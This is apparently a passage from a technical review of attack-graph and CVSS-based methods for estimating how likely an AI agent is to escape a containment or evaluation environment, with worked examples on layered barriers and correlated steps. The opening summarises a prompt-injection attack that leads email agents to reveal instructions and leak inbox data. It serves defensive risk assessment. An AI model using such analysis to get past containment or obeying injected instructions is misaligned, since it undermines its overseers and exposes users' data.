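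The second application answers email. The attacker first sends a message that tricks the agents into revealing their instructions. A second message gets the agent that writes replies to search the victim's inbox for sensitive emails and send their details to the attacker. The graph for this attack has six goals, the last of which is the data leak.

ATAG's graphs included every step of both attacks, but the researchers had written rules for these particular scenarios, including separate rules for misinformation and for data leakage. The case studies therefore show that ATAG can represent such attacks, but not that it would have predicted them.

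ATAG scores each step in a path by multiplying the success rates of the attacks it uses, the scores of the earlier goals it depends on, and a score assigned to the rule. If several rules lead to the same goal, ATAG uses the highest score. A path with two steps that each succeed half the time would score 0.25 if the rules were scored at 1. This product is a probability only if each success rate is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, but the rates in ATAG's database come from separate experiments. The case studies describe the paths but do not give their scores.

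ATAG models an outsider who attacks through the agents, so its success rate measures how often a model can be tricked. A containment test needs the rate at which an agent can break through a barrier, because the agent itself is the attacker. These rates could move in opposite directions, since a newer model might be harder to trick but better at finding flaws in software. Even a well-measured ATAG score therefore can't serve as the probability of a step in an escape. At most, it might help estimate whether an outsider could trick an agent into attempting to escape.

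### Risk models that use benchmark results

Other researchers have tried to derive the probabilities of attack steps from AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack that human criminals or governments carry out with AI help. It estimates how much that help increases the expected damage.

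The models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve. Experts then estimated how likely attackers with an AI of that ability would be to complete each step. If *B* is the hardest task solved and *s*ᵢ is success at step *i*, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

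P(success) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₂, *B*) × …

Each estimate assumes that the attackers completed the previous step. The researchers represented each attack as a Bayesian network, then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the result was.

The benchmark scores are measured, but converting a score into a step's probability takes judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connects the two. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. It had ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model simulate five experts.

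For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the language model's estimates with the human experts'. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. An escape estimate would mainly need probabilities, so the closer agreement there is somewhat encouraging, though the model and the experts could both be wrong. Oddly, in two scenarios, the expected damage fell when attackers gained the help of the best AI then available. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than the original data supported, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

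They also considered modelling attacks on one specific network, as an attack graph does, but rejected the idea for three reasons. A single network could not represent the variety of real targets, there was little data on specific networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many values. The first reason does not apply to an evaluation environment, where the aim is to assess that particular system, but the other two do. Direct tests of escape, such as those by Marchand and colleagues, can supply some of the missing data.

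*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the probabilities of successive attack steps. Its evidence of AI ability comes from an exercise in which agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Every agent starts with the same initial access, so the exercise is closer to containment than a model where attackers must first break in. But the paper uses it to estimate the yearly damage from cybercrime, and describes all its parameter values as illustrative.

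*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine benchmark results with other evidence, and illustrates the approach with phishing. Some of the same researchers later held a workshop with 22 experts. The resulting paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), concludes that there is no agreement on the best way to model AI risk. It also points out that CVSS and ATT&CK were designed for attacks by humans and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own. This limits any containment estimate that takes its steps or scores from those sources.

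### Whether anyone has published a containment estimate

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attack-graph estimate of how likely an agent is to escape from a real evaluation environment. A company or government agency may have published one elsewhere or kept one private.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the closest review of the subject, covers research on agents' hacking abilities and on containment, together with company reports of containment failures in 2026. The available measurements include success on hacking benchmarks and the length of software tasks that agents can complete. Siddik does not combine them into an estimate of how likely an incident is, because they measure different things under different conditions.

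Siddik recommends that testers list an agent's tools, its credentials and every route out of the environment, and check those routes before a test begins. An attack graph would need much of the same information, so the list would improve the facts it is built from. Testers would still need to find a probability for each step.

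## How a probability is calculated on an attack graph

Attack graphs like those MulVAL produces show which steps are possible, but not how likely an attacker is to complete them. To calculate a probability, an analyst gives each step a chance of success and combines these chances along the routes to the goal. Most published methods share this basic arithmetic but differ in how they handle overlapping routes, loops, and steps that tend to succeed or fail together.

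### The basic formulas

*An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) gives every step *e* two scores. The individual score *p*(*e*) is the chance that an attacker carries out the step once everything it requires is in place. The cumulative score *P*(*e*) is the chance that an attacker starting from the beginning reaches the step and completes it. Conditions, such as having an account on a certain machine, also have cumulative scores, and a condition that holds from the start has a score of 1.

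A step that needs several conditions at once multiplies their scores:

*P*(*e*) = *p*(*e*) × *P*(*c*₁) × *P*(*c*₂) × …

A condition that an attacker can reach in several ways has the score

*P*(*c*) = 1 − (1 − *P*(*e*₁)) × (1 − *P*(*e*₂)) × …

The attacker fails to reach the condition only if every step leading to it fails, so the second formula multiplies the steps' chances of failure and subtracts their product from one. In MulVAL's terms, the first formula handles AND and the second handles OR.

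In Wang and colleagues' example, an attacker at a workstation in a three-machine network wants full control of the database server. Singhal and Ou later reused this network. The file transfer weakness, which lets the attacker add a machine to a server's trusted list, has an individual score of 0.8. Logging in from a trusted machine scores 0.9. The flaw in the file server's login service and the local flaw on the database server each score 0.1. The scores are based on rough judgements, for example that a buffer overflow takes more skill than a remote login.

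| What the attacker achieves | Calculation | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the file server as a trusted machine | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Has ordinary access to the file server, by that login or the flawed login service | 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.1) | 0.748 |
| Uses the file-transfer weakness from the file server against the database server | 0.748 × 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Logs in to the database server from the file server | 0.598 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
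| Logs in to the database server directly from the workstation | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Has ordinary access to the database server, by either login | 1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.72) | 0.87 |
| Gains full control through the local flaw | 0.87 × 0.1 | 0.087 |

The probability of full control, 0.087, depends mostly on the last step, exploiting the local flaw. If the attacker were certain to reach the database server, the probability would rise only to 0.1. If the local flaw scored 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would rise to 0.44.

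Wang and colleagues interpret *p*(*e*) as the fraction of all the network's attackers who can and will carry out the step. They offered this interpretation in reply to critics who had objected that a probability is too abstract to measure security. A flaw that requires a valid account scores lower because fewer attackers are able to use it. A flaw also scores lower if it is easily detected or less exposed to the public, since fewer of the attackers who could use it will do so.

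This reading suits a company that faces many intruders, but it fits a single agent under test less well. "Can and will" also merges the agent's ability with its inclination, which an escape estimate has to keep separate. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses a definition closer to an escape test: the probability that a dedicated attacker who tries every route in the graph succeeds by at least one of them. The chance that anyone attacks at all is a separate number, which the paper sets to 1.

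### Routes that share a step

The formulas give the right answer only if the chances they combine are independent. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave removing it to future work. Homer and colleagues found that the assumption rarely held in graphs of real systems, where different routes to a goal usually shared some steps.

They illustrate the problem with an attacker who must first complete one step and can then try five others, any of which reaches the goal. Each step has a 0.5 chance of success. The chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, but the attacker gets to try them only half the time, so the correct answer is 0.48. Treating the five complete routes as independent, each with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or 0.76. This is too high because it in effect gives the attacker five separate attempts at the first step.

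Sharing causes the opposite error when a step needs several conditions at once. Suppose a step needs two conditions that both follow automatically once the attacker controls the web server, and the chance of controlling it is 0.2. The chance of having both conditions is also 0.2, but multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.04.

Homer and colleagues solve this by finding the shared privileges and considering separately the cases where the attacker has them and does not have them. Within each case, the remaining parts of the routes no longer affect each other, so ordinary multiplication works. The method then averages the cases, weighted by how likely each one is. If *D* stands for the shared privileges and *N* for a set of events whose joint probability is needed, the formula is

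Pr(*N*) = Σ Pr(*D*) × ∏ Pr(*n* | *D*),

where the sum covers every combination of having and lacking the privileges in *D*, and the product covers every event *n* in *N*. In the five-route example, *D* is the result of the first step. The attacker succeeds at it half the time and then has a 0.97 chance of reaching the goal, and fails at it half the time and has no chance, which gives 0.48.

The number of cases doubles with each shared privilege, so the method can become slow. Homer and colleagues timed it on artificial networks with ten flaws of each of three types on every host. With 100 groups of similar machines in each part of the network, the calculation took 1 minute 38 seconds when reaching the deepest target required one hop between subnetworks, and 46 minutes 36 seconds when it required three. With ten groups, the calculation took no more than three seconds. An evaluation environment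 is probably closer in size to the networks with ten groups.

### Loops

Loops appear because attackers can often move in both directions between two machines. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of reaching machine X directly, a 0.5 chance of reaching machine Y directly, and a 0.5 chance of crossing from either machine to the other. The attacker can reach X directly or through Y, so the correct probability of reaching X is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.25), or 0.625. The basic formula calculates X from Y and Y from X, and repeating it until the values stop changing gives 0.667 for both machines. This is too high because the formula counts going from X to Y and back as another way to reach X.

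If the only way into a loop is a step that already requires something inside it, no attacker can enter, and every probability in the loop is zero. If attackers can enter a loop at only one point, an analyst can delete the edge that leads back to that point without losing a real route. The loop between X and Y is harder because it has two entrances, so deleting either edge between them removes a real route to the node that edge leads to.

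Wang and colleagues therefore cut the loop differently for each node. They calculate the probability of X by removing every edge leading out of X, along with anything an attacker can then no longer reach, and applying the basic formulas to what remains. For Y, they start again from the full graph and remove the edges leading out of Y. Each result is the probability that an attacker reaches the node for the first time, so it counts no attacker twice. Their algorithm does this only for nodes in a loop that have more than one incoming edge, because the probability of any other node in the loop follows directly from that of its single predecessor.

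That handles loops but not shared steps, since Wang and colleagues still combine the routes as though they were independent. Homer and colleagues handle both. Within a loop, their program traces every route that visits no node more than once, and it treats arrivals at a node by different routes as separate versions of that node. It then works through the shared steps case by case, as before. Drawing out all of these routes in a graph without loops would usually make the graph exponentially larger, so the program stores partial results instead.

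### An example network

Singhal and Ou build up a small company network in three stages. They base each step's probability on the CVSS rating of the attack's complexity, using 0.2 for high, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low.

In the first stage, a web server that can be reached from the internet has a flaw that scores 0.2, so the attacker has a 0.2 chance of controlling it. The second stage adds a database server that only the web server can contact. Its flaw scores 0.6, so the attacker's chance of controlling the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This flaw has a CVSS severity rating of 8.5 out of 10, but the attacker will usually fail to reach it.

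The third stage adds employees' workstations, which can browse the internet and contact both servers. Their browser has a flaw, scored at 0.9, that an attacker can exploit if an employee opens a malicious page. Singhal and Ou put the chance that an employee visits the attacker's website at 0.8. If the attacker has taken over the company's web server, they put the chance that an employee picks up malicious content from it at 0.5. These two figures come from the tool's user, not from CVSS.

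The web server now matters twice, because it leads to the database directly and also through the workstations. The calculation therefore has two cases:

- The attacker controls the web server (probability 0.2) and can already contact the database.
- The attacker does not control the web server (probability 0.8). The only way to the database is through a workstation, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

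The chance of being able to contact the database is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72, or 0.776. Multiplying by 0.6 for the database flaw gives 0.47. The flaw is the same as in the second stage, but the risk has nearly quadrupled because of what employees might click on.

Treating the web server and the workstations as independent routes would give 0.474 instead of 0.466. The error is much smaller than in the five-route example because little of the workstations' risk comes from the web server. The graph also has a loop, since an attacker can use a captured workstation to attack the web server and a captured web server to infect a workstation. The loop doesn't change the result here because the attacker can already reach the web server from the internet.

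Homer and colleagues use the same network to compare possible repairs:

| Change to the network | Risk to database server | Risk to web server | Risk to workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Repair the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Repair the database server | 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Repair the workstations | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Block the workstations from the database | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

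Singhal and Ou's version of this table has 0.74 for the workstations after the web server is repaired. This appears to be a slip, since multiplying the inputs gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Repairing the database server protects it completely but requires taking it offline. Repairing the workstations or changing the firewall rules reduces the database's risk by about three quarters without changing the database server. Neither paper recommends one option, because the best choice depends on what each machine is worth and what each repair costs.

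### Bayesian attack graphs

The methods above calculate risk before an attack. A Bayesian attack graph can also revise the result after someone observes part of an attack. It is a Bayesian network in which each node is an uncertain fact and each edge means one fact affects the probability of another. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the node's probability for each combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete state of the network is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

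Tayouri and colleagues credit Liu and Man with the first Bayesian attack graph, in 2005. Frigault and Wang applied Bayesian networks to attack graphs in 2008. In the same year, they and two colleagues proposed a dynamic version, in which the probabilities change as attack code or patches appear.

Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2012), give a small example with four nodes. The probability that a remote attacker exists is 0.7. An attacker who exists has a 0.85 chance of exploiting a flaw in a server's file-transfer program and a 0.70 chance of exploiting a flaw in its remote-login program. The table for full control of the server is:

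| File-transfer flaw exploited | Remote-login flaw exploited | Chance of full control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | 0.65 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 |
| No | No | 0.00 |

Exploiting the remote-login flaw always gives full control. Exploiting only the file-transfer flaw gives full control 65% of the time. The overall probability is therefore 0.7 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.65), or 0.61. Treating the two flaws as independent would give 0.69, which is too high because both depend on whether there is an attacker.

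Now suppose an administrator discovers that someone has taken over the server. Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability that the attacker exploited the remote-login flaw:

P(login flaw | takeover) = P(takeover | login flaw) × P(login flaw) / P(takeover) = 1.00 × 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.81.

The probability was 0.49 before the discovery. The same calculation also raises the probabilities of later steps that the takeover makes possible. Someone monitoring an evaluation environment could use it after an alert, if the alert is reliable. Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula for several observations at once is less sound, because it multiplies their probabilities as if the observations were independent, which is wrong when one observed event led to another.

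Defences can also be nodes. In the same example, Poolsappasit and colleagues add an access control that lowers some entries in the table, which reduces the overall probability of a takeover from 61% to 38%. They chose the new entries by judgement, and two of them seem inconsistent. With the control in place, an attacker who has exploited both flaws has a 0.50 chance of full control, while one who has exploited only the file-transfer flaw has a 0.65 chance. The mathematics doesn't prevent such inconsistencies, so people have to check the tables as well as the graph.

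Poolsappasit and colleagues leave loops out of their graphs, arguing that an attacker gains nothing new by going round one. This is true for any single attacker's path. But when a loop has two entrances, like the one between X and Y, each edge is also part of a route that doesn't go round the loop, so deleting an edge can make the estimate too low.

#### Where the attacker starts

Muñoz-González and colleagues, in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, object to giving the starting node a probability below 1, as Poolsappasit and colleagues do. Their example is the three-machine network with a starting probability of 0.7. Evidence that the attacker has made the database server trust the file server raises the probabilities of all the other nodes, including those on the direct route from the workstation. There is no evidence that the attacker used the direct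 route, and its probability rises only because the evidence makes it certain that there is an attacker. With a starting probability of 1, the direct route's probability stays the same.

A starting probability of 1 also suits an agent under test. If the analyst lowered it to account for the chance that the agent doesn't try to escape, a low estimate could mean either that the barriers are strong or that the analyst thought an attempt was unlikely.

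#### Exact and approximate calculation

The simplest way to calculate a probability in a Bayesian network is to list every possible state of the network with its probability, then add up the probabilities of the relevant states. For a graph with 40 yes-or-no nodes, Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that this list would take up 8,192 gigabytes. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method stays fast on every graph as graphs grow.

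Exact methods use the graph's structure to avoid listing every combination of node states. Variable elimination removes one node at a time by summing over its possible states, and its speed depends heavily on the order of removal. Belief propagation passes summaries between neighbouring nodes and gives exact answers on a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes. The junction tree method groups the nodes into overlapping clusters that form a tree, then passes summaries between the clusters. The time and memory it needs depend mainly on the size of the largest cluster.

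Muñoz-González and colleagues tested these methods on artificial graphs. The junction tree method could handle graphs with hundreds of nodes, which they say correspond to networks with thousands. For networks made up of clusters of machines, as company networks often are, the time needed to update the probabilities after an observation grew only in proportion to the number of nodes. They also criticise Poolsappasit and colleagues for using forward-backward propagation, which is valid only when the nodes form a single chain.

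Approximate methods can handle larger or more interconnected graphs. Belief propagation is fast but may give a wrong answer on a graph that isn't a tree. Another method is to simulate many attacks and count the successes. With 10,000 simulated attacks, an estimate of 0.087 would have a standard error of about 0.003, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Simulation is much worse at measuring rare events. If the true probability were one in a million, 10,000 simulated attacks would almost certainly produce no successes. An escape probability may well be that small, but the graph of an evaluation environment is likely to be small enough for an exact calculation.

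### Other measures of network security

Researchers have proposed many other metrics computed from an attack graph, some of which need no probabilities. The table applies several of them to the three-machine network.

| Measure | Question | Answer for the three-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | What is the smallest number of steps an attacker needs? | 3 |
| Number of paths | How many different routes reach the goal? | 3 |
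| Weakest successful attacker | What is the least an attacker needs to have or be able to do? | Access to the workstation, and the ability to use the file-transfer weakness, remote login and the local flaw |
| Expected time or effort | How long, or how much work, would an attack take on average? | Requires an average time or effort for each step |
| Cumulative probability | How likely is an attacker to reach the goal? | 0.087 |

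Path length and path counts are easy to calculate, but they ignore how difficult each step is. A five-step route whose steps each succeed 90% of the time works 59% of the time. A one-step route might work only 1% of the time, but it would rank as more dangerous by path length. Path counts have a similar problem, because ten nearly impossible routes may matter less than one easy one.

The weakest-attacker measure doesn't require estimates of how often a step succeeds, but it can't rank some designs against each other. If an agent needs to exploit kernel flaws to escape one environment and guess passwords to escape another, neither environment is clearly safer. The measure still fits well with tests of particular abilities, since a tester could compare the minimum requirements for escape with what a given agent has done.

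Expected time and effort come closest to what Littlewood and colleagues asked for. According to Wang and colleagues, Dacier and other researchers in the 1990s assumed that an attacker's time to complete a step follows an exponential distribution, and used a Markov model, which describes random movement between states, to calculate the average time before a system fails. The averages along a single route add up, so a route with steps that average two, one and ten hours would take 13 hours on average. Homer and colleagues point out that the method needs a graph of the attacker's possible states, which can quickly become too large to build.

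Calculating the chance of success within a limited budget also requires knowing the shape of the distribution, not just its average. Under the exponential assumption, a step that takes ten hours on average has a 9.5% chance of succeeding in the first hour. It is uncertain whether this assumption holds for AI agents. It implies that the success rate at first rises almost in proportion to effort, whereas in Marchand and colleagues' tests the rate rose with the logarithm of effort. Those tests covered tasks of varying difficulty, though, so they don't rule out an exponential distribution for a single task.

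Other measures only rank things. Sawilla and Ou, as Homer and colleagues describe, adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to rank nodes by their usefulness to an attacker. The doctoral dissertation *Characterizing and aggregating attack graph-based security metric* argues that security has several dimensions and that every measure proposed until then captured only one, so it recommends combining them. For containment, reporting the shortest path and the weakest successful attacker alongside the escape probability would be more informative than the probability alone, because those two measures do not change when someone revises a guess about a step's chance of success.

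### The independence assumption

Homer and colleagues' method handles shared steps that appear in the graph, but steps can also be related for reasons the graph leaves out, such as an attacker's skill with a certain program. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, work in this field usually assumes that success on one machine does not change the chance of success with the same flaw on another, that an attacker does not get better during an attack, and that all attackers have the same skills. An agent that learns from its failed commands would violate the second assumption within a single test run.

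Homer and colleagues ran into the problem when analysing the Windows machines in a university department at Kansas State. One server had 67 flaws in four programs, 62 of them in the Firefox browser. Another had four flaws in two programs. The method gave the first a 0.99 chance of compromise and the second 0.89, but the department's administrator disagreed that they were almost equally bad. An attacker who doesn't know how to exploit Firefox gains little from its 62 flaws, while flaws spread over many programs give the attacker more chances to find a familiar one.

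The researchers then added a node to the graph for each vulnerable program, representing whether the attacker can exploit it at all. The uncertainty is now in this node, so attempts to exploit the program's flaws succeed or fail together. The results changed to 0.98 and 0.73. The server with few flaws had looked much worse than it was because the original calculation treated each flaw as an independent chance for the attacker to succeed.

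The same kind of link can also make an estimate too low. If an attacker must exploit the same flaw on two machines in a row, and the chance of success on each is 0.6, multiplying the two chances gives 0.36. But an attacker who succeeds once will very probably succeed again, so Homer and colleagues put the true probability of exploiting both close to 0.6.

Both effects can occur in one graph. In the three-machine network, every route to the database server uses the file-transfer weakness and the remote login, often more than once. Suppose an attacker can use each method either everywhere or nowhere. The chance of ordinary access to the database server is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 instead of 0.87, and the chance of full control falls from 0.087 to 0.072. The extra route through the file server's trusted login does not raise these chances, because any attacker who can use it can also take the direct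 route.

Containment usually consists of barriers in a row, and the danger there is underestimating the chance of escape. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting out of its container and a 1% chance of then getting out of the virtual machine around it. If the two are independent, the chance of passing both is one in 10,000. If an agent skilled enough to pass the first is always skilled enough to pass the second, the chance is one in 100. Measuring each barrier separately therefore doesn't show how well they work together. The formula needs the success rate at the second barrier among agents that have already passed the first. Using different kinds of barrier, as Babcock and colleagues recommended, makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because general hacking skill may help with all of them.

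#### Comparing designs

Many researchers use these probabilities to compare designs without relying on the exact values. Homer and colleagues admit that the true probabilities of individual steps are "virtually impossible to obtain". They argue that a correct calculation is still useful with poor inputs, because analysts can then trace a strange result to a particular input or assumption.

In their own example, the two university servers scored 0.98 and 0.73 even after the correction for related flaws, which would normally call for urgent repairs. The administrator disagreed, because most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely opened on a server, whereas the researchers had assumed a fixed 0.8 chance that someone would open one. The administrator agreed with the order of the two servers but thought the scores were too high.

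Comparisons are more reliable than absolute values when an error affects every design equally. In the company network with the web server and workstations, all routes to the database end with the same flaw, which scores 0.6. If the true value were 0.06, the database's risk would be ten times lower under every option that leaves the flaw in place, so the ranking of those options would not change. Some comparisons hold whatever the inputs are. Blocking a connection, for example, removes routes and adds none, so in this kind of graph it cannot increase the attacker's chance of success.

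An error that affects only one route can change which repair reduces the risk more. Repairing the workstations reduces the database's risk to 0.12, while repairing the web server reduces it only to 0.43. The second figure depends on the 0.8 chance that an employee visits the attacker's website. If that chance were 0.1, repairing the web server would reduce the risk to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.05, and would be the better choice. The two repairs are equally effective when the chance is about 0.22.

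When comparing evaluation environments, an analyst can be confident that adding a barrier to an existing design does not make escape easier, as long as the barrier introduces no new flaws. Choosing between a stronger virtual machine and stricter network rules is harder, because it depends on estimates of how difficult two different attacks are relative to each other, and an error in either estimate could change the answer.

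## Why CVSS scores are poor estimates of exploit probability

An attack graph calculation needs a probability of success for each step. Researchers have often derived these probabilities from Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) severity scores, which are free and cover most known flaws. But there is little evidence for the assumptions used to convert severity scores into probabilities.

### How a base score is made

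A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has maintained it since 2005. Its main output is the base score, which describes a flaw in general rather than on a particular machine.

To produce a base score, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. In version 3.1, released in 2019, most of these values have a numerical weight. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list them:

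| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack needs special preparation or conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What kind of account the attacker needs | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
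| Scope | Whether the attack affects anything outside the vulnerable component's authority | Unchanged or changed (no weight, but the formula differs) |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four metrics describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last three describe the damage. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes the formulas that combine them. For a flaw with unchanged scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives:

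Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact

Here *C*, *I* and *A* are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score is always rounded up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. The impact formula looks like the formula for the probability of reaching a goal by several independent routes, but its inputs are weights for damage, so the result is not a probability.

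Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) is a well-known example. This flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, let anyone who could connect to a server read parts of its memory. According to Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, its version 3 record describes a network attack of low complexity that needs no account and no user interaction. The scope is unchanged, the loss of confidentiality is high, and there is no loss of integrity or availability. The score is therefore:

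Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

Under version 2 of CVSS, the same flaw scored only 5.0.

Damage can contribute more to the base score than ease of attack. With unchanged scope, impact adds up to 5.9 points and exploitability at most 3.9, so flaws that differ greatly in difficulty can have the same score. For example, a network flaw with high attack complexity that requires an ordinary account but causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.5, the same as Heartbleed. Its exploitability is only 1.62, less than half of Heartbleed's, but its impact is 5.87. Such coincidences are common because, according to an essay on dotat.at, the metrics allow 2,592 combinations but there are only 101 possible scores.

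CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table. *CVSS v4*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the metrics fall into six groups called equivalence sets. The analyst's choices determine a level for each set, and the six levels together form a MacroVector. The table gives each MacroVector a score, which a further calculation adjusts for differences within that MacroVector.

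The first set combines Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* puts a flaw at the top level if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account and without help from a user. A flaw is at the bottom level if it meets none of these conditions or requires physical access. All others are in the middle. A kernel flaw that a program on the machine can exploit without a user's help is therefore at the same level as a browser flaw that works only if someone opens a malicious page. An agent alone on a test machine might be able to use the first but not the second.

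### Flaws that cross a containment boundary

In CVSS 3.1, the Scope metric records whether an attack crosses a security boundary. Manion gives escaping a virtual machine as an example of changed scope. When the scope changes, the Privileges Required weights rise to 0.68 for low and 0.5 for high, the impact formula changes, and the sum of exploitability and impact is multiplied by 1.08.

A CVSS base score alone doesn't reveal whether a flaw lets an attacker cross a security boundary, which CVSS records as a change in scope. According to Mell and colleagues, one of the four most common combinations of metrics in the NVD describes a local flaw of low complexity that requires an ordinary account, needs no user interaction and causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Such a flaw scores 7.8 if the scope is unchanged and 8.8 if it changes. If anyone could exploit it over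 a network without an account, the scores would be 9.8 and 10.0, which are closer together because the scale stops at 10. An analyst therefore has to look at the individual metrics to tell whether a flaw crosses a boundary.

Even the Scope metric can mislead. A flaw in the kernel that containers share with their host is hard to classify because the kernel has authority over both. An analyst could reasonably record the scope as unchanged even though the flaw lets a program leave its container. A search limited to records with changed scope would then miss it.

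Experienced users also find the Scope metric difficult. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 18 of them before the main study in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), and eight mentioned the difficulty without being prompted. An earlier study of scoring accuracy left Scope out because even CVSS's designers struggled to identify its correct value.

Version 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to subsequent systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows. For an escape from a virtual machine, the host would be a subsequent system. The separate ratings are more informative than a single yes-or-no choice, but they still describe the damage from a successful escape, not how likely the escape is to succeed.

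### Turning scores into probabilities

Researchers have converted CVSS data into probabilities in several ways. Singhal and Ou used only the attack complexity to set the step probabilities in their company network. CVSS version 3 has no medium complexity rating, so the 0.6 they assigned to that rating doesn't apply to newer records.

Poolsappasit and colleagues use the three exploitability metrics from version 2:

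P(success) = 2 × Access Vector × Access Complexity × Authentication

In CVSS version 2, the access vector has a weight of 1.0 for a network attack and 0.395 for a local one. Low complexity has a weight of 0.71, and an attack that needs no login has a weight of 0.704. Doubling the product of the three weights makes the highest possible result almost exactly 1.

The simplest conversion divides the base score by ten. The table applies all three conversions to Heartbleed and to the common local flaw with unchanged scope. For the local flaw, it assumes that a version 2 record would list low complexity and no further login.

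| Conversion | Heartbleed | Local flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity only (Singhal and Ou) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product of three weights (Poolsappasit and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Version 3.1 base score divided by ten | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The choice of conversion matters more when an attacker needs several steps. If an escape required exploiting two such local flaws, and success on one were independent of success on the other, the probability of escape would be 0.81 with the first conversion, 0.16 with the second and 0.61 with the third.

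The second conversion gives the local flaw a low probability because most attackers don't have access to the machine. An agent under test does, so that probability is too low. Attack graphs in general already represent the attacker's access and accounts as separate conditions, so a conversion that also lowers a step's probability because it requires them counts the same difficulty twice.

Singhal and Ou's conversion avoids this by ignoring access and privileges. Dividing the base score by ten has a different fault, because the estimate rises with the damage a flaw can do, and a flaw that destroys more data is not necessarily easier to exploit.

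### An equation fitted to expert opinion

The weights in the CVSS formula come from people's judgments of severity, not from measurements of attacks. Mell and colleagues describe how a FIRST working group developed the version 3 equation in 2014 and 2015. Its members scored a set of real vulnerabilities on the CVSS metrics and assigned each to one of five severity levels. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that gave each vulnerability a score in the range for its level.

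The mathematicians could not find an equation that gave every vulnerability a score in its range, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside it. The group didn't publish the data needed to repeat the work. The specification doesn't explain the weights, the constants, or why the impact formula for changed scope raises one term to the fifteenth power.

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, criticised the CVSS formula for not being "empirically or theoretically justified", as Wunder and colleagues report. One difficulty is that the metric values are ordered categories. A high-complexity flaw is harder to exploit than a low-complexity one, but the labels do not indicate how much harder. The weights of 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high imply that low complexity makes a flaw 1.75 times as exploitable, a ratio nobody has measured.

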